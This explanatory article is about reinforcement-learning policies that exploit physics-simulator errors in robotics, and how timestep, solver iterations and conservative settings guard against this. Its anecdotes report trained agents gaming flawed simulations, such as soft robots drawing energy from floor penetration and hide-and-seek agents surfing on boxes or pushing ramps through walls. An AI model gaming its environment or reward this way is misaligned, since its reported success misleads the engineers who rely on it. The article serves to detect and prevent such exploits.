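# Conservative simulator settings as a guard against policies that exploit the simulator

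## What does it mean to exploit a simulator, and which settings can guard against it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for each action and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In robotics, the result is a policy, a learned rule that maps a robot's observations, such as its joint angles and the tilt of its body, to its actions. The policy's return is the sum of its rewards over one trial, called an episode.

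Robots seldom do this learning on physical hardware. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On hardware, that would take months of continuous running, with falls and worn parts. A physics simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once on a graphics processor, and Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, counts 54 of 113 learning methods for robot hands that train this way. Engineers then run the finished policy on the physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

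A simulator only approximates physics, and training reinforces whatever scores well in that approximation, including behaviour that would fail anywhere else. To guard against this, engineers shorten the simulator's time steps, spend more computation on contact forces, slow or smooth the policy's commands, or give the simulated robot weaker motors than the real one has. Each change increases computing time, slows learning or limits what the robot can do.

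### One step of the simulation

A simulator advances in small jumps, and the simulated time that passes in one jump is the physics timestep. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used physics engine, lists 25 operations for a single jump. Most are bookkeeping around one equation of motion:

M·a + c = τ + F

Here M is the robot's inertia, a is the acceleration of its joints, c is the effect of gravity and rotation, τ is the torque from the motors, and F is the force from contacts and joint stops. Everything except F can be computed fairly directly. F is harder, and much of what a policy can exploit comes from how an engine computes it.

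Each timestep begins with collision detection, when the simulator lists every pair of bodies that touch or overlap at that instant. It does not check again until the next timestep. If the timestep is 5 milliseconds, a foot coming down at 2 metres per second moves a centimetre between checks, so it can be almost a centimetre inside the floor before the simulator detects any contact. The depth of this overlap is called the penetration.

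Next the simulator assembles a set of constraints for each contact. They require that the two bodies stop moving into each other and that friction stay below a fixed share of the force pressing them together. Joint stops are also constraints. Contact stiffness, which applies at this stage, determines how strongly the simulator pushes overlapping bodies apart. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that MuJoCo removes an overlap gradually over several timesteps, while PhysX, the engine inside NVIDIA's Isaac simulators, removes it within one timestep, subject to a speed limit that the user can set. Abuelsamen points out that how deeply bodies overlap depends more on the compliance somebody chose than on the engine.

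The motors come in before the simulator solves for F. A policy usually outputs target joint angles, and a PD controller, a low-level loop with a stiffness gain Kp and a damping gain Kd, turns each target into a torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

With Kp at 40 newton-metres per radian, a motionless joint half a radian from its target receives 20 newton-metres. If the simulated motor has a torque limit of 15 newton-metres, the simulator clips the torque to that value. Without a limit, it applies whatever torque the formula gives, even if no real motor of that size could deliver it.

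Solving for the contact and joint forces takes repeated passes, because the force at one foot changes the force at the others. In the common Gauss-Seidel method, the simulator adjusts one force component at a time, holding the rest fixed, then repeats. Each full pass is one solver iteration. MuJoCo's developers report that ten passes bring typical robot models practically to the exact answer, though some models are much harder. According to MuJoCo's newer manual, solvers usually stop early, and MuJoCo offers an automatic check that recomputes the forces from the resulting motion and records the mismatch. How much an early stop matters depends on the method. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) compared the main contact models and found that some common approximations can severely widen the gap to reality. The study examined physical accuracy and did not test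 whether policies exploit that gap.

Integration closes the step. Writing h for the physics timestep, v for velocity and q for position, the standard scheme is:

v(new) = v + h·a
q(new) = q + h·v(new)

The scheme treats acceleration as constant over each timestep h, which is a good approximation when h is small but a poor one for fast motion when h is large. The newer manual calls the timestep "perhaps the single most important parameter that the user can adjust."

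The policy acts less often than the physics updates. Decimation is the number of physics timesteps for which the simulator holds each policy action. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) uses a timestep of 0.005 seconds and a decimation of 4 for a four-legged Unitree Go2 in Isaac Sim, so the robot receives 50 new actions per simulated second while the physics updates 200 times.

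### Exploitation and ordinary brittleness

To exploit a simulator is to earn reward through behaviour that works only because the simulated physics is wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which breed candidate designs by score instead of adjusting one policy by reward. In one case, which predates most of today's robot learning, Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving the bodies of soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator used a larger timestep for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies with only a handful of cells. At the resulting large timestep, the lowest cells sank into the ground between updates, before collision detection could register them, and the engine then forced them back out. This push added energy that had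 no physical source, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

To fix this, the researchers increased damping on ground contact, raised the minimum body size, and changed the timestep calculation to reduce penetration. Lehman and colleagues give no scores from before and after these changes, so their account establishes that the exploit happened but not which change fixed it. The same collection describes an older, similar exploit in which Karl Sims's virtual swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that integration errors added up and propelled them.

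Sims's land creatures, by contrast, exploited a flaw in the score. He scored them on average ground speed over ten seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that simply fell over. Falling over is physically realistic, so no simulator setting would have prevented it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, explicitly separates flawed rewards from flawed environments. Its examples of flawed environments include hide-and-seek players, trained by reinforcement learning in MuJoCo, that "surfed" across the playground on top of boxes. They could do this because the simulation let them apply a force to themselves whether or not they stood on the ground. Other players pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and out of play. Changing the physics can fix flaws like these.

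Brittleness is a different failure from exploitation. A brittle policy's behavior would work under accurate physics, but with so little margin that small changes make it fail. Bao and colleagues describe a common source of brittleness, which is that policies train on exact, noise-free joint angles and velocities and then fail on hardware whose sensors add delay, drift and noise. Similarly, a gait tuned to a grippy floor may slip on a polished one, but it can still work on a real grippy floor, whereas vibrating would not propel Cheney's robots on any real floor.

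Many cases fall between the two. Bao and colleagues also note that simulators often model motors as perfect sources of torque, which encourages over-aggressive, badly timed policies. Such a policy earns part of its reward from torque that the real motor cannot produce, which is a form of exploitation even if the gait is otherwise ordinary. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, shows a similar case in which a policy with unrestricted control commanded a rapid oscillation that the physical motor did not reproduce. The paper suggests that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward", but acknowledges that its experiments do not prove this. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), from Google Research, goes further and calls the discovery of such inaccuracies inevitable, but this claim introduces a training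 method and is not based on a measured rate. The anecdotes cannot supply a rate either, because nobody collects the policies that did not exploit a simulator's errors.

### Two kinds of setting

An accuracy setting brings the simulation closer to the equations its designers intend it to solve. A pessimistic setting makes the simulated robot or world deliberately less favourable than the real one.

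| Setting and direction of change | Kind | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller physics timestep | Accuracy | Late detection of contact; integration error in fast motion |
| More solver iterations | Accuracy | Contact and joint forces still unfinished when the solver stops |
| Contact stiffness closer to the real material | Accuracy | Deeper penetration than real surfaces allow |
| Friction below the real value | Pessimistic | Grip that the real floor may not supply |
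| Lower control frequency (higher decimation) | Pessimistic | Reward from rapid commands that suit only the simulated dynamics |
| Action filters and rate limits | Pessimistic | Commands that change faster than a motor can follow |
| Joint, speed and torque limits below the hardware ratings | Pessimistic | Idealised motors and joints |
| Penalty on a learned model's uncertainty | Pessimistic | Wrong predictions far from the recorded data |

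Contact stiffness fits the scheme least well, because it is a number inside the equations that an engineer can move towards a measured value or deliberately past it. The last row covers learned dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state from recorded data and replace the physics engine. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found policies that exploited these models too.

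An engineer can stop refining an accuracy setting once the results no longer change. A finer value then only wastes processor time, as MuJoCo's manual says of the timestep. Lowering a torque limit has no similar stopping point. A limit at the motor's true rating simply models the motor, but any limit below that is pessimistic, and each further reduction gives up some ability that the robot really has.

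Accuracy settings make the simulator solve its own equations better, but they don't correct for physics that the equations omit. A perfect integrator would not have prevented box surfing, because the rule that let players push themselves through the air was part of the model. A pessimistic setting can help in such cases, even if nobody repairs the model, by keeping the policy away from the region where it can gain from the error. The fish researchers did this with a generator that turns a few gait parameters into smooth, band-limited motions, so the simulator had to be right only about motions of that type.

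Besides adjusting settings, engineers guard against exploitation with domain randomization, which varies simulator parameters during training so that the policy cannot rely on one set of values. They also run trials on hardware and test the policy in a second physics engine. In *Around the World* (2026), testing in a second engine revealed an integration artifact before the policy ran on a 270-gram quadruped.

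### The exploitation gap

To compare settings, one needs a number. The exploitation gap of a policy is its return under its training settings minus its return under more accurate reference settings:

G = J_train(policy) − J_ref(policy)

J is the average return over many episodes. Only the settings may differ. For example, if the reference halves the timestep from 5 to 2.5 milliseconds, the decimation has to double from 4 to 8. Otherwise the policy will also issue commands twice as often, and G will combine the effects of both changes.

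Suppose a policy scores 100 in training and 60 under finer settings, so that G is 40. That figure alone cannot show whether the finer settings defeated this policy or made the task harder for any policy. So the engineer trains a second policy from scratch under the finer settings, and it scores 95. The task is feasible there after all. The 40 points now split into two parts:

100 − 60 = (100 − 95) + (95 − 60) = 5 + 35

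Of the 40-point drop, the best policy so far also loses 5 points under the finer settings, though perhaps only through the luck of one training run. The other 35 are specific to the first policy. If the second policy had reached only 62, it would have accounted for 38 of the points, leaving 2 specific to the first policy, and it would have been reasonable to suspect that the problem lay in the task or the training.

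Optimisation tends to increase this gap. Let A be the best possible policy under the training settings and B the best under the reference. A does at least as well as B in training, and B does at least as well as A in the reference. Adding the two differences gives G(A) ≥ G(B). Selecting a policy by its training score therefore favours policies whose training scores are too high, even if the simulator's errors would lower a randomly chosen policy's score as often as raise it. Actual training reaches neither optimum, so the inequality describes a tendency and may not hold for a particular run.

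*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is the nearest published precedent. It studies policies trained on a finite sample of randomized simulators and calls the resulting optimism about their performance "simulation optimization bias". Its algorithm compares each candidate with reference solutions from other simulated domains and stops training once an upper confidence bound on the candidate's shortfall (the optimality gap) is small enough. The 35 points above are a rough, one-sample estimate of that kind of shortfall.

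*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines the sim-to-real gap in the same form, with reality in place of the reference settings. The sim-to-real gap therefore includes the effects of everything that differs on hardware, including sensors and worn gears. The exploitation gap is cheaper to measure and easier to repeat, but it misses any error that the training and reference settings share. The survey also reports that simulated navigation agents exploited a default collision setting that let them slide along walls. The correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603 with that default and 0.875 with a tuned collision response. The sliding is exploitation, but the correlations measure how well simulated performance predicts real performance, not how much reward the sliding earned.

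### Why someone has to look at the behaviour

A large gap still does not prove that a policy is exploiting the simulator. Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample from benchmarks in which a simulated robot arm places objects in containers. In one episode, a policy named LingBot-VA set a can inside a basket and let go. Because of a fault in its collision detection, PhysX then registered a deep overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, though the two were not touching. The engine removed the supposed overlap in a single timestep, which raised the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, failed in the same way.

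With the collision threshold corrected, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. Taking the faulty engine as the training settings and the repaired one as the reference gives a gap of −9 points. Swapping the two, as an engineer might after training in the repaired engine and testing in the faulty one, gives a gap of +9, even though the policy exploits nothing. "Finer" settings would not necessarily have helped, since extra solver iterations did not fix the fault. Errors that help a policy can also cancel errors that hurt it, so a gap near zero is only weak evidence that the policy is not exploiting the simulator.

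An ejection of this sort lasts one physics step, which falls between two frames of a video, so inspection has to cover individual timesteps. Zhou and colleagues log every body's position, speed and contacts at each step, with the penetration depth and the impulse. They can also replay an episode exactly except for one changed parameter. In some replays, they make the change only 0.1 seconds before the suspect event. This is sensible because a replay altered from the first step may drift away for reasons unrelated to the suspected error. According to MuJoCo's manual, even tiny numerical differences become significant as a simulation with contact runs on.

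The log should show whether the policy gets its reward through the error and whether its own actions repeatedly cause the error. Nineteen of LingBot-VA's successful episodes in the container tasks also contained an ejection, and in some of them the can may have dropped back into the basket by luck. The policy that fell from 100 to 60 would be exploiting the simulator if it regularly penetrated the floor and got a forward push after each correction. It would not be if its stride was sound and it tripped because the ground now pushes back a few milliseconds sooner, although the gap could be just as large.

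## How much exploitation does a smaller physics timestep remove?

A smaller physics timestep removes exploits that depend on late contact detection or integration error, but leaves most others in place. Cheney's vibrating soft robots, for example, depended on a large timestep. Researchers have apparently not published a test that scores one trained policy at two timesteps in the same engine, so it is unknown how much of the reward earned by ordinary robot policies depends on their timestep. Engineers understand the errors themselves, and simple arithmetic shows how a policy could exploit them.

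### Energy from integration

The simplest model of a contact is a spring that pushes an overlapping body back out of the floor. A body of mass m on a spring of stiffness k has a natural frequency ω = √(k/m). Its acceleration is −ω²·q, so in the standard integration scheme, known as semi-implicit Euler, the velocity update becomes

v(new) = v − h·ω²·q

The position update stays the same. Together, the two updates multiply the pair (q, v) by a matrix with determinant 1 and trace 2 − h²ω². If the trace is between −2 and 2, the body oscillates within fixed bounds. Outside that range the oscillation grows at every step, so the scheme is stable only if h < 2/ω. For a 1 kg body on a contact with stiffness 100,000 newtons per metre, ω is 316 radians per second and the timestep must be below about 6.3 milliseconds. At 7 milliseconds the oscillation grows 2.5-fold per step, or more than 9,000-fold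 in ten steps.

An engineer will usually notice a blow-up like that. Errors inside the stability limit are easier to miss and more useful to a policy. Suppose the same body lands at 2 metres per second with a timestep of 5 milliseconds, and is just touching the floor at one update. At the next update it is 10 millimetres deep, although a real spring of that stiffness would have stopped it at 6.3. The spring then pushes with 1,000 newtons for a full timestep, and the body leaves at 3 metres per second. Its kinetic energy has risen from 2 joules to 4.5. If it had been 6.7 millimetres deep at the first update after contact, it would have left at only about 1.3 metres per second.

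A policy that learned to time its landings could therefore gain energy from the floor. With a 1-millisecond timestep, the body leaves the floor at a speed within about 1.3% of its landing speed, whatever the timing.

Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, found a similar sensitivity in MuJoCo XLA, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. They simulated throwing simple shapes at a surface with stiff contacts. At the default timestep of 2 milliseconds, the error in the final position oscillated rapidly as they varied the initial velocity. They were studying the accuracy of gradients, not exploitation, but an error that varies this rapidly lets any optimiser select throws that score well only because of the error.

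Most robotics engines use implicit methods rather than a bare spring. These methods calculate the force from the state at the end of the step, which keeps them stable at much higher stiffness but adds artificial damping. They can still fail at long timesteps. *Parareal with a Learned Coarse Model for Robotic Manipulation* (2019), a study of robots pushing objects, ran MuJoCo at 1 millisecond because longer timesteps produced unrealistically large accelerations and then broke the simulation.

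### Overlap at impact

The other error is that the simulator detects contact late. This allows an overlap of roughly the impact speed times the timestep, so a foot landing at 2 metres per second can sink about a centimetre with a 5-millisecond timestep, but only about 2 millimetres with a 1-millisecond timestep. If the obstacle is thinner than the overlap, the body can pass through it. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) lists this "tunneling", along with interpenetration and jittering contact forces, among the artifacts that force engineers to use small timesteps.

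Some engines avoid this kind of overlap. According to Abuelsamen, it arises in engines that forbid bodies in contact from moving towards each other, because any leftover approach speed becomes overlap during integration. Engines that instead require the gap to be zero or more at the end of the step don't have this error. *Dojo* (2022) describes one such engine and tests it by dropping a simulated Atlas humanoid at timesteps of 100, 10 and 1 milliseconds. The robot's feet stayed above the floor by a tiny fraction of a millimetre at all three. In MuJoCo, the simulation failed at 100 milliseconds, and the feet sank 28 millimetres at 10 milliseconds and 46 millimetres at 1 millisecond.

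In MuJoCo, penetration was deeper at the smaller timestep. The chosen contact stiffness explains some penetration at any timestep, but not the increase. The drop test measured physical accuracy and did not involve a learned policy.

A smaller timestep can also make the solver push overlapping bodies apart faster. In *Small Steps in Physics Simulation*, Macklin, Storey and colleagues (2019) point out that to remove an existing overlap in one step, a solver must separate the bodies at a speed equal to the overlap depth divided by the timestep. For a 1 millimetre overlap, that is 0.2 metres per second with a timestep of 5 milliseconds and 2 metres per second with a timestep of 0.5 milliseconds. Overlap from impact shrinks along with the timestep, so the separation speed stays roughly the same. The danger is overlap from other sources, such as an episode that starts with a foot already inside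 the floor. Macklin and colleagues cap the separation speed to deal with this.

### The grasp test

The best-known evidence on timesteps in robotics comes from *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015). They simulated an arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom, based on the Shadow Hand, used fixed springs and dampers to close its fingers around a capsule, and let the arm swing. They repeated this at many timesteps, each double the last, and recorded the largest timestep at which the hand still held the capsule at the end.

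| Engine | Largest timestep that held the object |
|---|---|
| Bullet | 1/32 ms |
| ODE | 1/4 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |

The best and worst engines differ by a factor of about 500. Erez and colleagues disclose that they wrote MuJoCo. They also say that each value is accurate only to within a factor of two, and that the other engines might do better with different tuning.

Differences in the finger controllers may explain part of the spread. MuJoCo's built-in controller handled damping implicitly. For Bullet, Erez and colleagues wrote an explicit controller, which calculates the damping torque from the speed at the start of the step. Explicit damping is stable only if the timestep h is below about 2I/Kd, where I is the inertia of the moving part and Kd is the damping gain. With the study's gain of 0.005, a 10-gram finger segment 2.5 centimetres long would need a timestep below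 about 0.8 milliseconds, even when gripping nothing.

All four engines held the capsule at a small enough timestep, so the grasp should work under each engine's physics model. At timesteps above an engine's limit, simulation error made the grasp fail, which would have lowered the reward of a policy trained at those timesteps. Large timesteps also produce errors that raise the reward, and only those can become exploits. The grasp test measures physical accuracy, not how often a learning algorithm would find such errors.

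The 2015 limits also don't carry over to other tasks. MuJoCo tolerated a timestep of 16 milliseconds in the grasp but only 1 millisecond in the pushing study. According to Abuelsamen, Isaac Gym, a later simulator built on PhysX, runs its Shadow Hand tasks at 8.3 milliseconds, about four times the 2015 PhysX limit. Walking usually tolerates larger timesteps than grasping, because a walking robot makes a few brief contacts with ground far heavier than itself, while a hand keeps many contacts close to slipping on an object much lighter than the hand.

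### Substeps against solver iterations

Substepping splits one long timestep into several short ones. To find the better use of a fixed computing budget, Macklin and colleagues compared one step of n solver iterations with n substeps of one iteration each. The substeps gave clearly better results.

The reason is how far bodies drift before the solver corrects them. In one step of length h, gravity and other external forces displace a body by an amount proportional to h². Halving the timestep therefore reduces the error the solver must correct in each step to a quarter. The solver must make twice as many corrections, but each starts much closer to a valid position.

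The hardest test was a chain of 20 particles, spaced a centimetre apart, with a weight at the bottom 100,000 times heavier than a particle. The bottom of the chain strayed by up to 322.1 metres with 100 iterations and 3.2 metres with 100 substeps. Substeps reduced the error a hundredfold, but the simulated 20-centimetre chain was still unusable.

A chain of rigid bodies with a mass ratio of 1,000 resembled a robot more closely. With one step of 100 iterations, each frame took 4 milliseconds to compute and the joints had visible gaps. With 500 iterations, each frame took 17 milliseconds and the chain still stretched. With 100 substeps, each frame took 6 milliseconds and the chain stayed stiff. In another test, a stack of capsules under a heavy box collapsed with 100 iterations but stood with 100 substeps.

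Macklin and colleagues get part of the saving by running collision detection once per frame and reusing the resulting list of contacts in every substep. The list includes anything within a safety margin of each body's predicted path. This shortcut matters for exploitation because a body that changes course can still hit something that is not on the list, and the simulator will not respond until the next frame. An engineer who adds substeps to stop late detection should therefore check whether the engine looks for new contacts in each one.

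Errors in damping and other velocity-dependent forces shrink only in proportion to the timestep h, and when steps are very short, 32-bit arithmetic can round a small movement to zero. The experiments compared physical accuracy, mostly for computer graphics, and included no trained policies. The comparison is less clear for PhysX, because Abuelsamen describes its current solver as folding substeps into its iterations.

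### Timesteps that adapt

A fixed timestep has to be short enough for the hardest impact, and it wastes computation the rest of the time. An adaptive integrator shortens the step only when it needs to. It calculates the next state in two ways, one more accurate than the other, and treats the difference e as an estimate of the error. Kurtz and Castro do this by comparing one full step with two half steps. If e exceeds the tolerance ε that the user has chosen, the integrator rejects the step and tries again with

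h(new) = h·(ε/e)^(1/p)

where p describes how quickly the error falls as the step shrinks. With p = 2, an error four times the tolerance halves the timestep.

At an impact, velocity changes so abruptly that almost any timestep looks inaccurate. Kurtz and Castro therefore judge the error by position alone, and report that this cut simulation times more than tenfold in scenes with many contacts. In their demonstration, a two-armed robot drops a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then tips them onto a wire dish rack. With fixed-step methods, the objects rattled or passed through the wires. Kurtz and Castro's integrator avoided both problems and ran at more than three times real-time speed.

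Paulus and colleagues added adaptive timesteps to MuJoCo XLA. For a bouncing cube, the errors in the outcome and its gradient fell by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. Each parallel copy of the simulation has its own timestep, so a collision in one does not shorten the steps in the others.

These results concern accuracy and speed, and neither study set out to test whether an adaptive integrator reduces exploitation. It looks promising for that purpose because it takes smaller steps when a policy causes a violent contact. However, the tolerance limits only the error of each single step, so a policy could still benefit by repeating a small favourable error thousands of times.

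### Training at one timestep and testing at another

Measuring this directly would mean training a policy at a coarse timestep and then scoring it, unchanged, at a finer one. The closest recent experiment is in *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to make a simulated humanoid walk more smoothly. Its standard MuJoCo setup divides each 15-millisecond step into five 3-millisecond substeps. When *PhySA* retrained the policy with a single physics step of 16.7 milliseconds (1/60 of a second), joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, averaged over three training runs. The paper reports that the policy's control frequency did not change.

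Fu and colleagues attribute the increase in joint acceleration to spikes in the contact force, which the five substeps had averaged out. That may be the whole explanation, since the coarser timestep would make any policy's motion rougher. Alternatively, the retrained policies may have learned jerky movements that increased their returns only at that timestep. Running them again with 3-millisecond substeps and comparing the returns would help distinguish these explanations. The published result gives joint acceleration after retraining, so we can't calculate an exploitation gap from it.

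Training curves are even weaker evidence, since a policy that has found an exploit will also converge. *GS-Playground* (2026) reports that its solver allows larger timesteps in quadruped locomotion without harming physical fidelity or training convergence. The paper's successful runs on a physical quadruped and humanoid are better evidence of fidelity, but they test transfer to hardware and do not isolate the effect of the timestep.

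Comparisons between engines come closer to the right measurement because they score the same policy twice. *∇Mimic* (2026) tested humanoid policies in the engine they were trained in and in a second one, with the same robot model and ten solver iterations in both. Policies from early in training scored up to about 0.01 higher in their training engine. After three hours of training, the difference was too small to measure. Policies that relied heavily on a quirk of the training engine should have scored lower in the second, but this comparison would not reveal an error common to both engines.

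### The halved-timestep test

An engineer can run the missing experiment in an afternoon. It measures a trained policy's exploitation gap by comparing the original settings with reference settings that use half the physics timestep and twice the decimation. Both simulations run from the same starting states, over enough episodes to average out random variation.

An engineer who shortens the timestep has to make sure every other setting keeps its physical meaning. Erez and colleagues found that Bullet's joint damping setting roughly specifies the fraction of speed that remains after each timestep. Halving the timestep applies that fraction twice as often, so the joints become more heavily damped unless the engineer adjusts the setting.

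Shortening the timestep tends to reduce the artificial damping that the integrator adds. Macklin and colleagues found this effect, and they recommend adding explicit damping to the model instead. A policy that kept its balance only because of the artificial damping will score worse at the finer timestep. It was exploiting the simulator in the sense used here, even if its gait looked ordinary.

One halving reveals only part of the error. Euler integration has a total error roughly proportional to h, so if the return follows the same pattern,

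J(h) ≈ J(0) + c·h, and J(h) − J(h/2) ≈ c·h/2

where J(0) is the return at an infinitely small timestep and c is a constant. Suppose a policy scores 100 at 4 milliseconds, 94 at 2 and 91 at 1. The drops of 6 and 3 fit the pattern, and continuing it leads to a score of about 88. The timestep was therefore worth about 12 points to the policy, twice what the first halving showed. If the second drop is as large as the first, the timesteps are still too coarse for this estimate, or the engineer has changed something else by accident.

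Two simulations of the same policy at different timesteps will soon drift apart even if the policy exploits nothing, so comparing whole trajectories reveals little about exploitation. Erez and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring each engine's accuracy. They recorded a reference run with a timestep of 1/64 of a millisecond, restarted the simulation from points along it with a larger timestep, and measured how far each short segment deviated from the reference. The same procedure can show where in a trained policy's gait the timestep matters. If the large deviations coincide with moments when the robot gains speed, the engineer knows which contacts to inspect.

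If a policy performs much worse when tested at a finer timestep, a second policy still has to be trained at that timestep to rule out the possibility that the task is simply harder there. The test needs only a few hundred episodes, but retraining at half the timestep takes roughly twice the physics computation of the original training.

### Errors that remain at any timestep

Erez and colleagues separate integration errors, which disappear as the timestep approaches zero, from errors in the model, which do not. An incorrect friction coefficient is a model error. If the simulated floor has a coefficient of 1.0 and the real one 0.5, a 10-kilogram robot can push off sideways with up to 98 newtons in simulation but only 49 in reality. A smaller timestep does not close this gap, because the simulator still uses the wrong coefficient.

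A smaller timestep also doesn't correct an idealised motor model. Bao and colleagues explain that current takes time to build up in a real motor's electrical circuit, which smooths and delays torque commands. A simulated motor without this effect delivers any torque instantly. Shortening the timestep may even help a policy that relies on rapid commands, because the simulation then reproduces the instant changes in torque more accurately.

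Some contact errors also remain at smaller timesteps. Kurtz and Castro describe an artifact called gliding, in which a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface, at a height that grows with its speed. In MuJoCo and one of the Drake simulator's contact solvers, this height also grows with the contact's damping and does not vanish as the timestep shrinks. A shuffling gait might benefit from gliding.

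Missing physics can matter far more than numerical precision. In *∇Mimic*, an existing policy called InstantTrack scored 0.87 with collisions between the robot's own limbs switched off and 0.75 with them on. This 0.12 drop is about twelve times the largest difference between the two engines. The score alone does not show whether the policy had benefited from limbs passing through each other or could not cope with the new contacts.

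A policy can therefore pass the halved-timestep test and still depend on the physics engine it was trained in. *PolySim* (2025) trained a humanoid in Isaac Gym, with domain randomization, to reproduce one athletic motion. The policy succeeded 100% of the time in the Genesis simulator and 10% of the time in MuJoCo. Training in Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym together left the MuJoCo success rate at 10%, and adding Genesis raised it to 100%.

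## Do extra solver iterations make a simulator harder to exploit?

Extra solver iterations remove the error that comes from stopping the contact-force calculation early. That error can be large when a robot grips something light and negligible when it walks on flat ground. Other errors remain however many iterations the solver runs, and in one test more iterations made the outcome worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists solver tolerance (the error a solver may leave behind) among the settings that determine which artifacts a policy can find, but doesn't measure its effect. Apparently nobody has published a study that varies only the iteration count and measures the effect on a trained policy, so the answer has to be inferred from how solvers work and from a few similar experiments.

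### Why one contact force depends on the others

Suppose two fingertips squeeze a small block. If the left finger pushes harder, the block moves against the right finger, and the force there has to change too. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, write the relation as

v(new) = v(free) + G·f·h

Here v(free) is the velocity the contact points would have without contact forces, f is the list of forces and h is the physics timestep. G is the Delassus matrix, whose diagonal entries give each force's effect on its own contact and whose off-diagonal entries give its effect on the others. If the off-diagonal entries were all zero, the simulator could calculate each force separately and finish in one pass.

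For the squeezed block, ignoring friction and scaling the diagonal to 1, the matrix is

G = [[1, a], [a, 1]]

If the block has mass m and each finger resists motion like a mass M, then a = −M/(M + m). A Gauss-Seidel sweep first corrects the left force while holding the right one fixed, so an error e in the right force puts an error of −a·e into the left. The sweep then corrects the right force using the new left one, which leaves an error of a²·e. Each sweep therefore multiplies the error by a², so the sign of a doesn't affect how fast the solver converges.

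For a 10-gram block, the results are:

| Effective mass of each finger | a | Error left after 4 sweeps | After 8 sweeps | Sweeps to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.002% | 4 |
| 90 g | 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 22 |
| 990 g | 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 230 |

If the solver starts from zero force and stops after four sweeps, the squeeze is too weak. The fingers sink into the block, and friction is also too low because its limit is proportional to the squeeze.

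Many solvers start from the previous timestep's forces instead of from zero, which is called warm-starting. While the grip is steady, the error shrinks from one timestep to the next, but it returns when the forces change suddenly. If the fingers open, for example, some of the old gripping force may remain after the first few sweeps, so the block stays held slightly too long. Because the policy controls when the hand grips, presses and lets go, training can favour actions timed to benefit from these errors.

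### Heavy objects on light ones

The same arithmetic applies to a heavy object resting on a light one. If each object has a single contact under it, every sweep multiplies the error by M/(M + m), where M is now the upper mass and m the lower. For a 1-kilogram box on a 100-gram tray, starting from zero, the first sweep supports about 91 grams of the box. After four sweeps, 68% of the box's weight is still unsupported, and the box and tray sink into the floor together.

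Le Lidec and colleagues tested a far more extreme stack, a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube. They reimplemented the main solvers in one code base so that other differences between the engines could not affect the comparison, and allowed up to 10,000 iterations per timestep. Projected Gauss-Seidel and the RaiSim simulator's solver, which solve the contacts one at a time, reached that limit and produced unrealistic motion. In the single-contact version of this stack, 10,000 iterations would still leave 99% of the error. Methods that solve all the contacts together handled the stack, and Gauss-Seidel became more accurate as the cubes' masses became more similar.

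Redundant contacts cause a different problem. A cube on the floor touches it at four corners, and many combinations of corner forces would keep it still. In Le Lidec and colleagues' tests, the solvers that handle contacts one at a time settled on combinations in which the friction forces at the corners pulled against each other and stretched the cube. With Gauss-Seidel, these internal forces vanished once the cube began to slide.

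The internal forces did not change the cube's motion, so a policy cannot exploit them here if its reward depends only on motion. A reward or observation based on contact force could be exploitable, because a force sensor on a real robot might not measure the same values. More iterations would not remove these spurious forces, since they already satisfy the contact equations.

### What one iteration does

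In projected Gauss-Seidel, each iteration is a sweep like those above, except that the solver clips each force after updating it, so that surfaces can push but not pull and friction stays within its limit. Each sweep takes little computation, and the simulator can stop after any of them. On contact problems from a standing quadruped and a standing humanoid, Le Lidec and colleagues found that the method reached moderate accuracy fairly quickly, but in complex cases stalled before reaching high accuracy.

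PhysX offers a variant of projected Gauss-Seidel called temporal Gauss-Seidel. It still handles contacts one at a time, but it spreads the timestep over the iterations, so later iterations work with updated positions. *Simulation Tuning*, a guide to the Isaac Gym simulator's settings, recommends the temporal method wherever possible. According to the guide, substeps have a large advantage over iterations under the projected method but a smaller one under the temporal method.

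PhysX also has two iteration counts. Isaac Gym defaults to four position iterations and one velocity iteration. The guide advises raising only the position count, because velocity iterations can slow convergence, and it calls zero velocity iterations a good default for the temporal solver. But velocity iterations also reduce the energy that bodies gain from penetration, and the same kind of energy propelled Cheney's soft robots. Setting the count to zero to help convergence may therefore remove a guard against exploitation. The guide gives no measurements to confirm or rule this out.

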